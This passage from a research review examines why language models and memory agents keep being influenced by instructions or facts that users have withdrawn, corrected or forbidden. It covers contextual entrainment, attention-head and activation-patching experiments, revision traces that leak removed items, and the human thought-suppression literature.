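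In 100 cases, an agent succeeded with the direct version and also attempted four equivalent versions. It failed at least one of the four in 35 of those cases. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that success can depend on how the user arrived at the requirements. But an agent does not produce the same program every time. If each new attempt had a 10% chance of failing for unrelated reasons, agents would fail at least one of the four in about 34% of cases (1 − 0.9⁴). There were also more failures when requirements were merely repeated (19) than when they were replaced (8) or cancelled (13). The results therefore give little reason to think that withdrawn requirements caused the failures.

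### Instructions in stored memories

Many agents save information from one conversation and retrieve it in later ones, so a user's request to forget something has to change the stored record as well as the next reply. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory agent that stored a user's message "please forget that I take sertraline" as an especially important memory, because the model that selected memories treated it as a request to remember. The agent failed all nine development questions that tested this kind of forgetting until a patch corrected the problem.

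Other agents fail later, when they use the memory. In tests with 400 scenarios, *STALE* (2026) found that models could recognise a memory as outdated without applying the new information. Questions that presupposed the old information also easily misled them. The first finding resembles the result in Llama, which could list a rule as withdrawn and still follow it.

Common tests can miss such failures. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) reports that these tests check whether a reply contains the right information but do not penalise it for also including obsolete information. Scores fell considerably for every model and memory agent when this was penalised. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) notes that earlier tests of updating did not check whether the old facts were still in memory. It introduces a test of explicit requests to forget, including requests to discard outdated preferences.

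Deleting the original record of an instruction may not end its influence, because an agent may already have used it to write a summary, a plan or a new rule, and any of these could keep influencing later replies. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends checking each of them separately. This continued influence is inferred from how such agents work, not measured. Much of the other evidence on memory concerns facts about users, so it is less certain how often agents act on withdrawn instructions from earlier conversations.

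### Disclosing an item by mentioning its removal

A model can comply with a request to withdraw information and still reveal it. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) describes a conversation in which a user asked an assistant to remove a password from some code before sharing it. The assistant replaced the password with "[removed]" but repeated the password in a comment about the edit, where anyone who received the code could read it.

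Such a remark may help a user who only wants to know what changed, and it is not a relapse. It becomes a problem when the text goes to someone who was not supposed to learn about the item.

Zhang and colleagues call such remarks *revision traces*. They found them in 8.8% of replies to 26,753 requests for revision in public collections of real conversations. In the largest collection, the rate was 36.8% when users withdrew something and 5.4% when they replaced it with something else. The rate may be lower for replacements because they give the model new content to write.

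Zhang and colleagues then tested six models, including GPT-5.6, on 100 tasks such as writing a message or a report for a third person. After a withdrawal, about half of the replies contained a revision trace. The withdrawn item remained elsewhere in the text in only 3.1% of replies. Even so, another model that saw only the finished reply could identify the item in about 13% of cases. When the researchers deleted the sentences about the edit, the number of identifiable items fell from 303 to 24. Deleting unrelated sentences of similar length left 293 items identifiable.

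A model might mention an omission whether or not the user had ever asked for the item. Zhang and colleagues checked this with conversations that ended in the same requirements:

| What the user does | Reply mentions the omission | Item can be identified |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes the item early, without ever requesting it | 33.2% | 4.3% |
| Excludes the item in the last message, without ever requesting it | 48.7% | 5.9% |
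| Requests the item and then withdraws it | 64.6% | 14.7% |

The effect comes partly from the timing of the exclusion and partly from the earlier request. Adding the earlier request to a late exclusion raised the share of replies that mentioned the omission by 16 percentage points and more than doubled the share that revealed the item.

Most of the remarks came before or after the text that the user wanted to send, so a careful user could delete most of them. A remark appeared inside that text in only 4.6% of replies in ordinary conversations, and in 13.8% when the model worked as an agent with files. Instructions to the model helped less reliably. In four of the models, a warning that the whole reply would go to the recipient reduced the share of replies with revision traces from about 60% to 36%, and an instruction to return only the finished text reduced it to 27.5%.

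A filter that deleted sentences about the edit was more effective. It reduced the share of replies that revealed the item from 13.7% to 1.3% in ordinary conversations and from 13.4% to 3.1% in agents' work. However, the filter had a list of names for each withdrawn item, which a developer would have to work out from the conversation.

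## Why does replaced text keep its influence inside the model?

A correction adds text to the context but does not change what the model has already computed from the old text. Most current language models are *causal transformers*, in which the computation at each token uses only that token and earlier ones.

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for each token, which researchers call the token's *state*. Suppose the context is "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." The state of "Thursday" depends only on that word and the words before it, so it is the same whether or not a correction follows. The states of later words can reflect the correction, but when the model has to name the day, its attention can draw on the state of "Thursday" as well as on those later states.

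Software usually stores what attention needs from these states in a *key-value cache*. *Back from the Future* (2026) explains that this saves the model from computing it again for every new token. Old text would keep its influence even without the cache, because recomputing everything from the same text would produce the same states.

The model could still ignore the old states and draw only on the correction. Whether it does so is a question for experiments.

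### Words that have appeared become likelier

Language models give higher probability to words that have appeared in their context, even irrelevant ones. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this *contextual entrainment* in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They tested five models on questions such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", preceded by a related fact, an unrelated fact or one random word, such as "Promotion".

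Even the random word, "Promotion", became a more likely answer. A word like this usually starts with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and appearing in the context could make it 10 to 100 times more likely. The model would still seldom answer with it.

The effect can also help a model find the right answer. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top choices included "love" and "football". They included "Spanish" when the prompt first stated that Russian is the main language of Russia.

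Contextual entrainment might contribute to relapse in the `audit_log` example, because both the original demand and its cancellation contain the function's name. It explains less well why a model keeps writing in capitals after the user withdraws that rule, since the model is not repeating a word from the instruction.

### Whole sentences and larger models

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested whole sentences in 26 models. For a sentence in the context, they calculated

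entrainment = mean log P(token | context and question) − mean log P(token | question alone)

where the mean covers the tokens of that sentence. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.72.

In the Qwen3 family, the entrainment of opinion statements fell from 3.91 nats in the smallest model to 3.35 in the 32-billion-parameter model. Each token of the repeated sentence therefore became about 50 times as likely in the smallest model and 29 times as likely in the larger one. Larger models were also less prone to repeat true statements, but slightly more prone to repeat false ones.

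Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found a different pattern for single words in two older families of models. In one family, as model size increased, the increase in a word's raw score shrank from 9.69 to 2.30 when the word came from a false statement, but grew from 0.82 to 1.97 when the word was random. The effect of size therefore depends on the text and on whether researchers measure a word or a sentence.

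A model can also become less likely to repeat a text even as the text influences its other replies more. In Liu and Chu's experiments, an opinion on one topic raised the probability of a similar opinion on another, and this effect grew with model size. This may be why Su and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models acted on stray remarks more often, since acting on a remark rarely involves repeating it.

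These changes in probability can affect answers. The version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning answered 79% of factual questions correctly when each question appeared alone, but only 45% when a true statement about something else came first. The instruction-tuned version's accuracy fell only from 79% to 73%.

### The attention heads behind the effect

Each layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, which calculate attention in parallel with different weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in total. Niu and colleagues searched for a small set of heads that they could switch off to increase the correct answer's lead over the distracting word.

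For questions about capital cities, they found 36 such heads. In one example, the context claimed that the capital of Germany was Moscow, and the question asked for the capital of Nigeria. Across the test questions, the distracting word ranked about 1,757th among possible next tokens without the context and 38th with it. When the 36 heads were switched off, it dropped to about 1,290th. The correct answer ranked first throughout, so on these questions the effect made a wrong answer more likely without making it the top prediction.

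The number of heads ranged from 30 to 110 (about 3% to 11% of the total) across 15 kinds of fact. Each kind of fact had a different set, so Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads were specific to the task. Later studies found that many of them are shared.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, selected 80 heads using a mixture of 19 kinds of relation, such as countries and capitals or animals and their categories. Of these, 75 also appeared in at least one set selected using a single relation. On average, a single-relation set shared 33 heads with the mixed set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. The mixed set also reduced distraction about as well as the single-relation sets did. But single-relation sets worked best on their own relation, so there seems to be a common core of heads along with more specialised ones.

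Turning off the heads shared by many relations lowers accuracy less than turning off heads selected for each relation, but it also removes less of the effect. Liu and Chu found that turning off the shared heads, 2% to 4% of the total, reduced entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11 nats on average, while turning off the relation-specific heads reduced it to 0.05. Without any distracting context, turning off the shared heads lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the relation-specific heads.

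### Corrected statements

Contextual entrainment affects any word that has appeared in the context. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether a statement that is later corrected in the context has an influence beyond this effect.

Ding first used sentences that readers tend to misread, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Until the reader reaches "ran", the deer seems to be what the man hunted. After such a sentence, models were more likely to treat a noun in a new sentence as the object of the verb before it. The effect was about three quarters as strong as after a sentence in which the man actually hunted the deer.

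To find out where this effect came from, Ding used *activation patching*, which replaces some of a model's internal states with states from another text to see how the output changes. Ding replaced the states of "the deer" with those from a version of the sentence in which a comma after "hunted" prevents the misreading. This removed nearly all of the effect in the two largest models tested, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" did not weaken it. The effect therefore came from states the models had computed before the misreading became apparent.

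For corrected statements, Ding wrote 200 short texts about matters such as meeting days, home cities and start times. In the meeting example, the model reads both sentences and then has to continue "To confirm, the meeting is on". The control text begins with "The dinner is on Thursday" instead, so it mentions Thursday just as often but not as the day of the meeting. The influence of the old value is then

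pull = log [P(Thursday) / P(Monday)] after the corrected text − log [P(Thursday) / P(Monday)] after the control text

The control removes the part of the effect that comes from merely mentioning Thursday. A pull of one nat means the corrected statement multiplies the odds of "Thursday" relative to "Monday" by 2.72.

| Model | Pull in nats | Odds of the old value multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.56 | 1.8 |
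| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.57 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.79 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.88 | 6.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.17 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 2.26 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −2.23 | 0.1 |

In eight of the nine models, the old value still had a pull, meaning that its odds against the new value were higher than after the control text. This does not show that the models still preferred the old value, although Ding describes them that way. For example, if the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" were 1 to 100 after the control text, a pull of 1.88 nats would raise them to about 6.6 to 100, and the model would still nearly always answer "Monday".

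Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved away from the old value, whereas the same model without instruction tuning moved towards it. Instruction tuning may have trained the model to avoid values that a user has corrected. It does not always have this effect, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still had a pull of 1.79 nats towards the old value.

### Two routes from the old statement to the answer

The old value, "Thursday", can reach the answer in two ways. The model may attend directly to the old statement when it produces the answer. Or it may have attended to the old statement earlier, while processing the correction. The internal states for the correction's words would then contain information about "Thursday", and the model could pass it into the answer by attending to those words.

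Ding separated these routes with *attention knockout*, which blocks chosen positions in a text from using information from certain others. As a check, Ding first blocked the answer from using information from the correction. The pull towards the old value grew in all nine models, as expected if the correction had been weakening it.

The next table shows how much of the pull remained when Ding blocked access to the old statement:

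| Model | Answer cannot draw on the old statement | Later text cannot draw on the old statement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 110% | 12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 164% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 134% | −6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 208% | −3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 112% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% | −20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 113% |

In the first five models, the old value influenced the answer mainly through later text. Hiding the old statement from the answer did not reduce the old value's influence, and in Qwen3-8B-Base it doubled it. Perhaps direct access to the old statement helps that model identify which value the correction replaced.

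Qwen2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that its answer draws on the old statement directly. Ding describes the second block as covering all later positions, but the answer could presumably still access the old statement, because otherwise the pull would probably not have survived. Llama-3.1-70B seems to use both routes. Qwen2.5-32B also seems to draw on the old statement directly, but its initial pull was so small that percentages mean little.

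Ding also used activation patching to replace the old statement's states with states from a text that labelled the statement a mistake before giving it. Ding had predicted that this would reduce the statement's pull, but in the eight models that showed a pull, between 72% and 108% of it remained. This further suggests that the old statement's own states are often not the main carrier of its influence.

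Irrelevant text can also affect an answer indirectly. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put sentences such as "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", which lowered the score of "Berlin". When they stopped attention heads in the middle layers from attending to the irrelevant sentence from the final position, they recovered very little of the loss. Replacing these heads' output at that position with their output when the sentence is absent recovered 41% to 90%. The sentence had therefore changed other information that the heads used. The replacement also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a sentence that gave the right answer, so it is not a practical remedy.

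### Superseded values in dialogue

Ding's texts are only a few sentences long. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied longer conversations in which a user looks for things such as hotels and restaurants. The user might ask for a restaurant in the north of the city and later change this to the centre. The model then has to search a database for restaurants in the centre.

The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal states of eight instruction-tuned models. After a value changed, a classifier applied to the states where the user had first given the old value distinguished it from the new one 87% to 90% of the time. The old value remained readable there because of the architecture, and this result does not show that the model uses it.

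To test that, Dokme and Heck built 214 pairs of dialogues for each model. Both dialogues in a pair contained the same value in the same place, but only one ended with a cue that replaced it. The researchers then hid the old mention from all later text and measured

change in support = log [P(old value) / P(new value)] with the mention hidden − the same quantity with it visible

The change averaged −14.66 when the first value still applied and −6.31 when the user had replaced it, so the update weakened the old mention's influence by more than half without removing it. Part of the second figure is expected, because hiding the only mention of a value should make that value less likely anyway.

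Right after a value changed, all eight models depended more on the mention of the new value than on the mention of the old one. Four turns later, four of the models depended more on the old mention, and the other four showed no clear difference. This may be because later text had by then incorporated the new value, so the models needed its original mention less.

Old mentions also caused some errors. Dokme and Heck reran cases in which a model had searched with an outdated value, this time with the old mention hidden. This corrected 17 of 28 errors (61%) in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 (39%) in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Hiding random or unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%. The method requires knowing in advance which value is outdated, so it helps to diagnose these errors but not to prevent them.

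### Hiding old text and recomputing what follows

If later states carry the influence of an old record, hiding the record should leave some of that influence in place. Recomputing the later states without the record should remove that influence. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared these two methods in *Positions Are Not Facts*.

In one of their examples, a text names Mike Mignola as the creator of the character Abe Sapien and later changes this to Andrew Stanton. It also gives each man's employer. The researchers asked who employs the creator now and who employed the creator according to the earlier records. They tested three models on 600 such cases:

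| Model | Current question: record hidden | Current question: later states recomputed | Earlier question: record hidden | Earlier question: later states recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 94% | 74% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 96% | 82% | 45% |

The models could still answer most questions about the past with the old record hidden, because later states had kept some of the record's content. Recomputing these states removed much of that content and improved answers about the present in both Qwen models. The smaller gain in Llama could be due to chance.

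Removing old text can also discard information the model still needs. In another task, the first record gives a duration of 12 hours, and the second changes the number to 18 and includes an instruction to keep the earlier unit. When the researchers hid the whole first record, six of eight models gave fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit, and others gave the right quantity but did not stop writing. When the researchers hid only the number 12, all eight models answered every question completely.

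*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes a similar problem in decisions based on a record. When one field changed, updating only that field's stored states did not change the decision, because later states already contained a conclusion based on the old value. Recomputing the affected states corrected the decision. Appending a prominent correction also worked, so a correction can be enough even if the old value still has some influence.

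### Erasing part of a conversation

The same kind of relay can happen in the visible text, when a model's replies repeat or depend on something the user later wants to delete. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found such cases in commercial chatbots. ChatGPT mentioned a fact again after the user asked it to forget it. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but referred to it later, because the fact was still in the chat history. Gemini let users delete individual messages, but its replies to other messages still revealed the information.

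In another example, a user tells a model that they live in Paris and then asks for help with other things. Even after that message and the model's acknowledgement are deleted, later replies still reveal the location. Limiting the model to the last five messages does not remove the information either. By the eighth message, the first is no longer in the context, but the eighth draws on the fourth, which drew on the first.

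Ohrimenko therefore proposes deleting a message along with every reply generated with it in context, every reply generated with one of those replies in context, and so on. This rule can delete replies that the message didn't affect, since being in the context doesn't guarantee influence. In an ordinary chatbot, it would delete everything after the message, because each reply has the whole conversation in its context. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, instead gives the model only the few earlier messages most relevant to each new one and records which it used. In tests, DeLLM deleted most of the targeted information while still answering questions about the rest.

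### From statements to instructions

These experiments on replaced text used facts, values and personal information. None tested an instruction that a user had withdrawn, so using them to explain relapse requires some assumptions.

One assumption is that a cancellation works like a correction. In Ding's texts, "Monday" replaces "Thursday" and competes with it directly. A user who cancels the instruction to use `audit_log` usually names no replacement function. The old instruction might therefore have less competition, or the model might process the cancellation differently.

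Another assumption is that a shift in probability is large enough to change behaviour. Suppose the odds of a model defining the cancelled function were 1 to 100 without any pull from the old demand. A pull of 2 nats would raise them to about 7 to 100, and the model would relapse regularly. If the odds were 1 to 100,000, a set of 600 programs would almost never contain a relapse, even with the same pull. The stronger models' perfect record in Zhu's experiment therefore doesn't rule out some remaining influence, but it is not evidence of any. Ding tested only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, most of them without instruction tuning, so the pull may be weaker or absent in the strongest commercial models.

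In Zhu's experiments, a reminder left some relapse, but rewriting the specification without the old demand left none. This is consistent with old text keeping its influence, but also with the model confusing cancelled demands with current ones.

Attention knockout could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could rerun Zhu's conversations and block the model's attention to the original demand while it writes the program. In a second run, they could block that attention while the model processes the cancellation and later messages. If relapse fell only in the second run, the old demand would be acting through later text, as in most of Ding's models. A control conversation where the user asked for `audit_log` in a different program would show how much of the effect came from mentioning the name alone.

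## Can telling a model to ignore or avoid something remove its influence?

Telling a model to avoid something usually makes it less likely to appear in the output, but rarely removes its influence entirely. Suppose the user whose memo came back as JSON adds "do not output JSON" to the request. This prohibits JSON, but it also repeats the word in the context. Models give higher probability to words that have already appeared there, so the prohibition could also push the model toward JSON.

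People who say that prohibitions backfire may mean any of three things, and each requires a different comparison:

| Claim | What researchers need to compare |
|---|---|
| The model still represents the forbidden concept | Internal states after a prohibition and when nothing brings up the concept |
| The prohibition makes the word likelier than no instruction would | The word's probability with and without the prohibition |
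| The prohibition makes the word likelier than a mention would | The word's probability after a prohibition and after a mention that forbids nothing |

A model can represent a concept without being more likely to write about it. It may even need to represent the concept to avoid it.

### Suppressed thoughts in people

The idea that prohibitions backfire comes from psychology. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, asked 34 students to say whatever came to mind for five minutes and to ring a bell if they thought of a white bear. Half had to try not to think of one, and then spent another five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the same tasks in the opposite order. On average, they rang the bell or mentioned the bear this many times:

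| Group | While trying not to think of it | While trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed the thought first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Thought of the bear first | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The students could not keep the bear out of mind, but they thought of it much less often than when they were trying to think of it. When those who had suppressed the thought later tried to think of the bear, they did so more often than those who had started with that task. This paradoxical increase is called the *rebound effect*. The comparison is imperfect because the task came second for one group and first for the other.

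In a second experiment, people later thought of the bear an average of 34.1 times if they had first suppressed the thought and 15.5 times if they had not. A third group, told to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind during suppression, later thought of the bear 21 times. Thinking of the Volkswagen did not reliably reduce thoughts of the bear during suppression itself. Wegner and colleagues suggest that people without a fixed replacement turn to whatever is around them, such as a light switch, and that these things later remind them of the bear.

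Wegner set out a broader account, *ironic process theory*, in *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994). It holds that people who try to control their thoughts start two processes. The first takes effort and searches for thoughts that fit the state they want. The second takes little effort and looks for the unwanted thought, to check whether the first process is needed. According to *When the Antidote is the Poison*, the second process can override the first when people are stressed, distracted or short of time, and bring about the thought they wanted to avoid.

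Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, tested this theory by combining 31 studies that compared people who suppressed a thought with people who concentrated on it. The suppressors had the thought less, by 1.38 standard deviations, when they had no extra mental load, but more, by 0.34 standard deviations (plausibly between 0.07 and 0.61), when they had a load such as a string of digits to memorise. This fits the theory, but few studies used a load. Those that found the effect mostly measured thoughts indirectly, for example through reaction times, so the measurement method may explain part of the difference.

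The evidence for a rebound is weaker. Wang and colleagues found an average rebound of 0.19 standard deviations, but they could no longer distinguish it from zero after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. They warn that this correction is unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. An earlier meta-analysis by Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) found a small to moderate rebound that depended on the thought and on how researchers measured it.

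### Does the model still represent the forbidden concept?

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained probes to recognise 17 concepts, such as "white bear" and "knife", from a model's internal activity. They then gave models requests such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone or with an instruction to include a white bear or not to mention one. Another version prohibited the bear without naming it, describing it as a large white mammal living in arctic regions.

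The table shows the probes' average scores, where 1 means that the probe is certain the concept is present:

| Model | Concept absent | Indirect prohibition | Request to include the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Direct prohibitions gave a similar pattern in most of Llama's layers. In the last layer, for example, the scores at the words related to the concept were 0.26 when the concept was absent, 0.85 after a prohibition and 0.87 after a request to include it.

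In a few early layers, the concept scored higher after a prohibition than after a request. The largest difference, 0.67 after a prohibition and 0.37 after a request, came from measuring only the last token. The wording may explain this difference, since the concept's name comes at the end of "Do not mention white bear" but in the middle of "Include white bear in the description."

These results show that a prohibition does not erase the concept. They are not evidence that the prohibition keeps it active, because a model that reads the words "white bear", or a description of one, will represent the animal regardless of the rest of the sentence. Measuring the model's activity while it writes about something else would be more informative.

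In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers asked models to write a particular sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". They measured how closely the models' internal activity during the sentence matched a pattern that represents the word. In every model tested, regardless of capability, the match was weaker when the model was told not to think about the word, but still above the baseline. A concept can therefore remain active while a model writes about something else, though this might happen simply because the word appears in the prompt.

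It is less clear whether the remaining activity affects what a model writes. Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how similar Llama's replies were in meaning to the forbidden concept. Forbidding the concept raised the similarity by 0.012 compared with the plain request, about a tenth as much as asking for the concept did. But an unrelated prohibition, such as "Do not mention flowers", raised it slightly more, so the effect may have little to do with the forbidden concept. The comparison is uneven, though, because the researchers left out replies that named the concept when it was forbidden but kept them when the prohibition was unrelated.

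### Does a prohibition make the forbidden word likelier?

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured the effect of forbidding a word as the change in that word's probability when the prohibition was added to the prompt. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete 2,500 prompts, such as "The capital of France is", with one word. One version of each prompt also forbade the expected word, here "Paris". The influence formula replaces a missing instruction with neutral text, but Rana left the prohibition out without replacing it.

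Rana took 16 samples from each prompt with the prohibition, 40,000 in total. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when the word's original probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%. Individual prompts varied widely around these averages. The task is unusually hard, since there may be no good one-word answer once "Paris" is forbidden. In ordinary writing, a model can more easily find another wording.

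Rana classed a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer still contained the word:

| Original probability of the word | Change in successes | Change in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | −2 percentage points | +41 percentage points |
| 80% or more | −90 percentage points | −19 percentage points |

Among the most likely words, the prohibition succeeded about as often as it failed, so it lowered their probability by about 56 points on average. Among the least likely words, it failed on only 62 of 1,004 prompts. The large increases in probability in those cases roughly cancelled out the small decreases in the rest, so the average barely changed.

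The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27.2% of the 624 failures and 12.8% of the 1,876 successes, which is about 410 prompts in total, or one in six. A prohibition can therefore make a word more likely than it would be with no instruction, but in this model it usually did not. Part of the difference between failures and successes is expected, because the model fails only if the word is still probable after the prohibition.

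Most failures happened because the prohibition was too weak. In 40% of them, the word's probability fell by more than 10 percentage points, but not far enough. In another 33%, it fell by less than that or stayed the same.

Rana found that the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes, so this pattern cannot explain why some prohibitions fail. In an earlier version of the study, Rana had not checked how common the pattern was in successes.

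Failures and successes differed mainly in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Besides attention, each layer has a *feed-forward network*, which processes each token's state separately. In the final layer, this network raised the score of the most likely forbidden words by 12.4 points in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention lowered it by only 0.8 points in failures and 1.2 in successes. Replacing the late-layer states with those from the prompt without the prohibition made the forbidden word more likely in successes, so these states carry the prohibition's effect.

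### Is a prohibition worse than a mention?

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested nine open models on 5,000 prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." They added up to 1,024 tokens of other text and measured the probability of "sheep" at the end. They report that models show an ironic rebound, which they define as

rebound = log₂ P(word, after the prohibition and some added text) − mean log₂ P(word, after the prohibition and the longest added text)

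In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rebound reached about 13 bits, meaning that the word was about 8,000 times as likely as after the longest text. But the formula compares two probabilities that both follow the prohibition, so the result shows only that the word was more likely soon after the prohibition than much later. That might also happen after "Please mention sheep" or any other sentence about sheep. Mann and colleagues assume that by the end of the longest text the prohibition no longer has an effect and the word is back to its natural probability. They also describe a comparison with prompts that contain no prohibition, but give no figures for it.

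In nearly every combination of model and added text, the rebound had halved within the first quarter of the range of text lengths, although the title of their study suggests that a busy model is more prone to rebound, as people under mental load seem to be. The rebound was generally stronger when the added text was about a related subject, such as cows and pigs, than when it was repetitive, possibly because "sheep" fits well after a passage about farm animals whether or not anyone has forbidden the word. One of the largest models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound.

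Ramnauth and Scassellati's results allow a more direct comparison. Llama named the concept in 48% of replies when asked to include it and in 10% when the prompt did not mention it. They report that it never named the concept when directly told not to, but this figure seems to exclude the replies that did name it. Only 375 of 408 replies remained in the analysis. Even if all 33 missing replies named the concept, the rate would be 8%.

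In these tests, models were no more likely to name a concept when told to avoid it than when asked for it. Anthropic's experiment suggests the same about internal activity. Neither study shows how a prohibition compares with a neutral mention, such as "My neighbour keeps sheep". Researchers could test this by giving a model the same writing task with a prohibition, with a neutral mention of equal length, and with no mention.

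### Telling a model to disregard text

An instruction such as "ignore any notes in the memo" refers to the unwanted text without mentioning "JSON" again, but the original line stays in the context. People often fail to ignore information when told to, too. Wegner and colleagues cite studies in which evidence influenced jurors who had been told to disregard it, and in which irrelevant information influenced people's estimates even when they were offered money to ignore it.

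Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. Developers sometimes have questions and good answers but no reasoning that connects them, so they ask a model to write reasoning that they can use to train other models. The model can see the answer and may argue backwards from it, so developers tell it not to reveal the answer until the end.

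To measure how much the answer still guides the reasoning, Peng and colleagues calculated

dependence = average over tokens of (uncertainty about the next token without the answer − uncertainty with the answer)

If seeing the answer makes the model much surer of each next word, the dependence is high. The researchers also measured how many of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning. They rescaled both scores, so only the differences between rows matter:

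| What the model had to do | Shared words | Dependence on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that leads to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 |
| The same, without revealing the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 |
| The same, with a stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 |
| Write an outline of abstract steps and then follow it | 30.3 | 33.3 |

The ban slightly reduced the number of shared words but made the reasoning more dependent on the answer. Peng and colleagues explain this with Wegner's theory, arguing that the model has to keep checking for the answer to avoid revealing it. But the model also still had to reach the answer, which gave it a reason to keep using it. It was told not to reveal the answer, rather than to disregard it, so the result may not carry over to a stray note that the model does not need.

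Giving the model an outline worked better. The outline listed steps such as "calculate the ratio", but not their results. The outlined reasoning was also better training data. Qwen3-8B scored 39.4 on a test of longer conversations after training on it, compared with 38.2 after training on ordinary reasoning and 33.0 after training on reasoning written under the stronger warning.

It is safest to delete unwanted text from a prompt, because an instruction to disregard it leaves it in the context. If that is not possible, it may help to describe the desired result. For example, "Reply in French prose" rules out JSON without naming it. This advice has some support from Peng and colleagues' outlines and from the replacement note that reduced relapse in Zhu's experiments. Rana recommends wordings that avoid the forbidden word, such as "do not mention any cities" instead of "do not say Paris", but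 did not test them.

Telling a model not to use a word is still useful when the model would otherwise probably use it. The instruction helps less when the word is unlikely anyway, and may occasionally lead the model to use it. If a word must never appear, a developer can have software search the finished reply for it.

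## How alike are the human and the model effects?

An instruction that the present task does not call for can influence both people and language models, even if they have never carried it out. It is uncertain how much further the likeness goes, because researchers have rarely tested people and models under the same conditions. In this table, "inferred" means that an entry rests on related evidence:

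| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure | Tested: delays, usually under 100 ms, and a few more errors | Tested: changed outputs, from almost none to most replies, and shifts in probability |
| Is practice necessary? | Tested: no, though it strengthens the effect | Tested: no. Inferred: examples in the context strengthen the effect |
| Is an intention to act necessary? | Tested: apparently not, but preparing to act makes the effect likelier | Unknown |
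| What does a mental load or second task do? | Tested: some kinds of load remove the effect and others do not | Unknown for irrelevant instructions. Tested for accuracy in general: it often falls |
| What does cancellation do? | Tested: many people stop, but some still respond | Tested: strong models stop in simple tasks, but small ones sometimes relapse |
| What does deliberation do? | Inferred: more time helps against habits, but perhaps not against cancelled instructions | Tested: it helps some models and harms others |

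The effects in the first row have no common scale, because the human effects are measured in milliseconds and the model effects in shifts in probability. Ren and Wang (2026) had the same problem in *Automatic or Controlled?*, where they gave people and models the same kind of word task. They compared only the pattern of results, such as whether an effect helps or hinders and whether it fades as other material comes in between. The other rows of the table also compare patterns.

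### Load, cancellation and deliberation

A second task can lower a model's accuracy, but the effect varies with the type of problem. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, asked five open models to keep three words in mind while they solved a problem. Accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points on mathematics problems, but fell by 1.3 points on chains of facts and by 6.5 points on analogies. The words stayed in the prompt, so the models did not have to remember them as a person would.

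Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured the longest row of identical items a model can usually count correctly. Claude Sonnet 5's limit fell to 67% of its normal length when it also had to follow a chain of pointers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell to 81% when it also had to apply a rule to a grid. Gemini's drop was not clearly larger than the one caused by harmless text of the same length, and other added tasks had no reliable effect.

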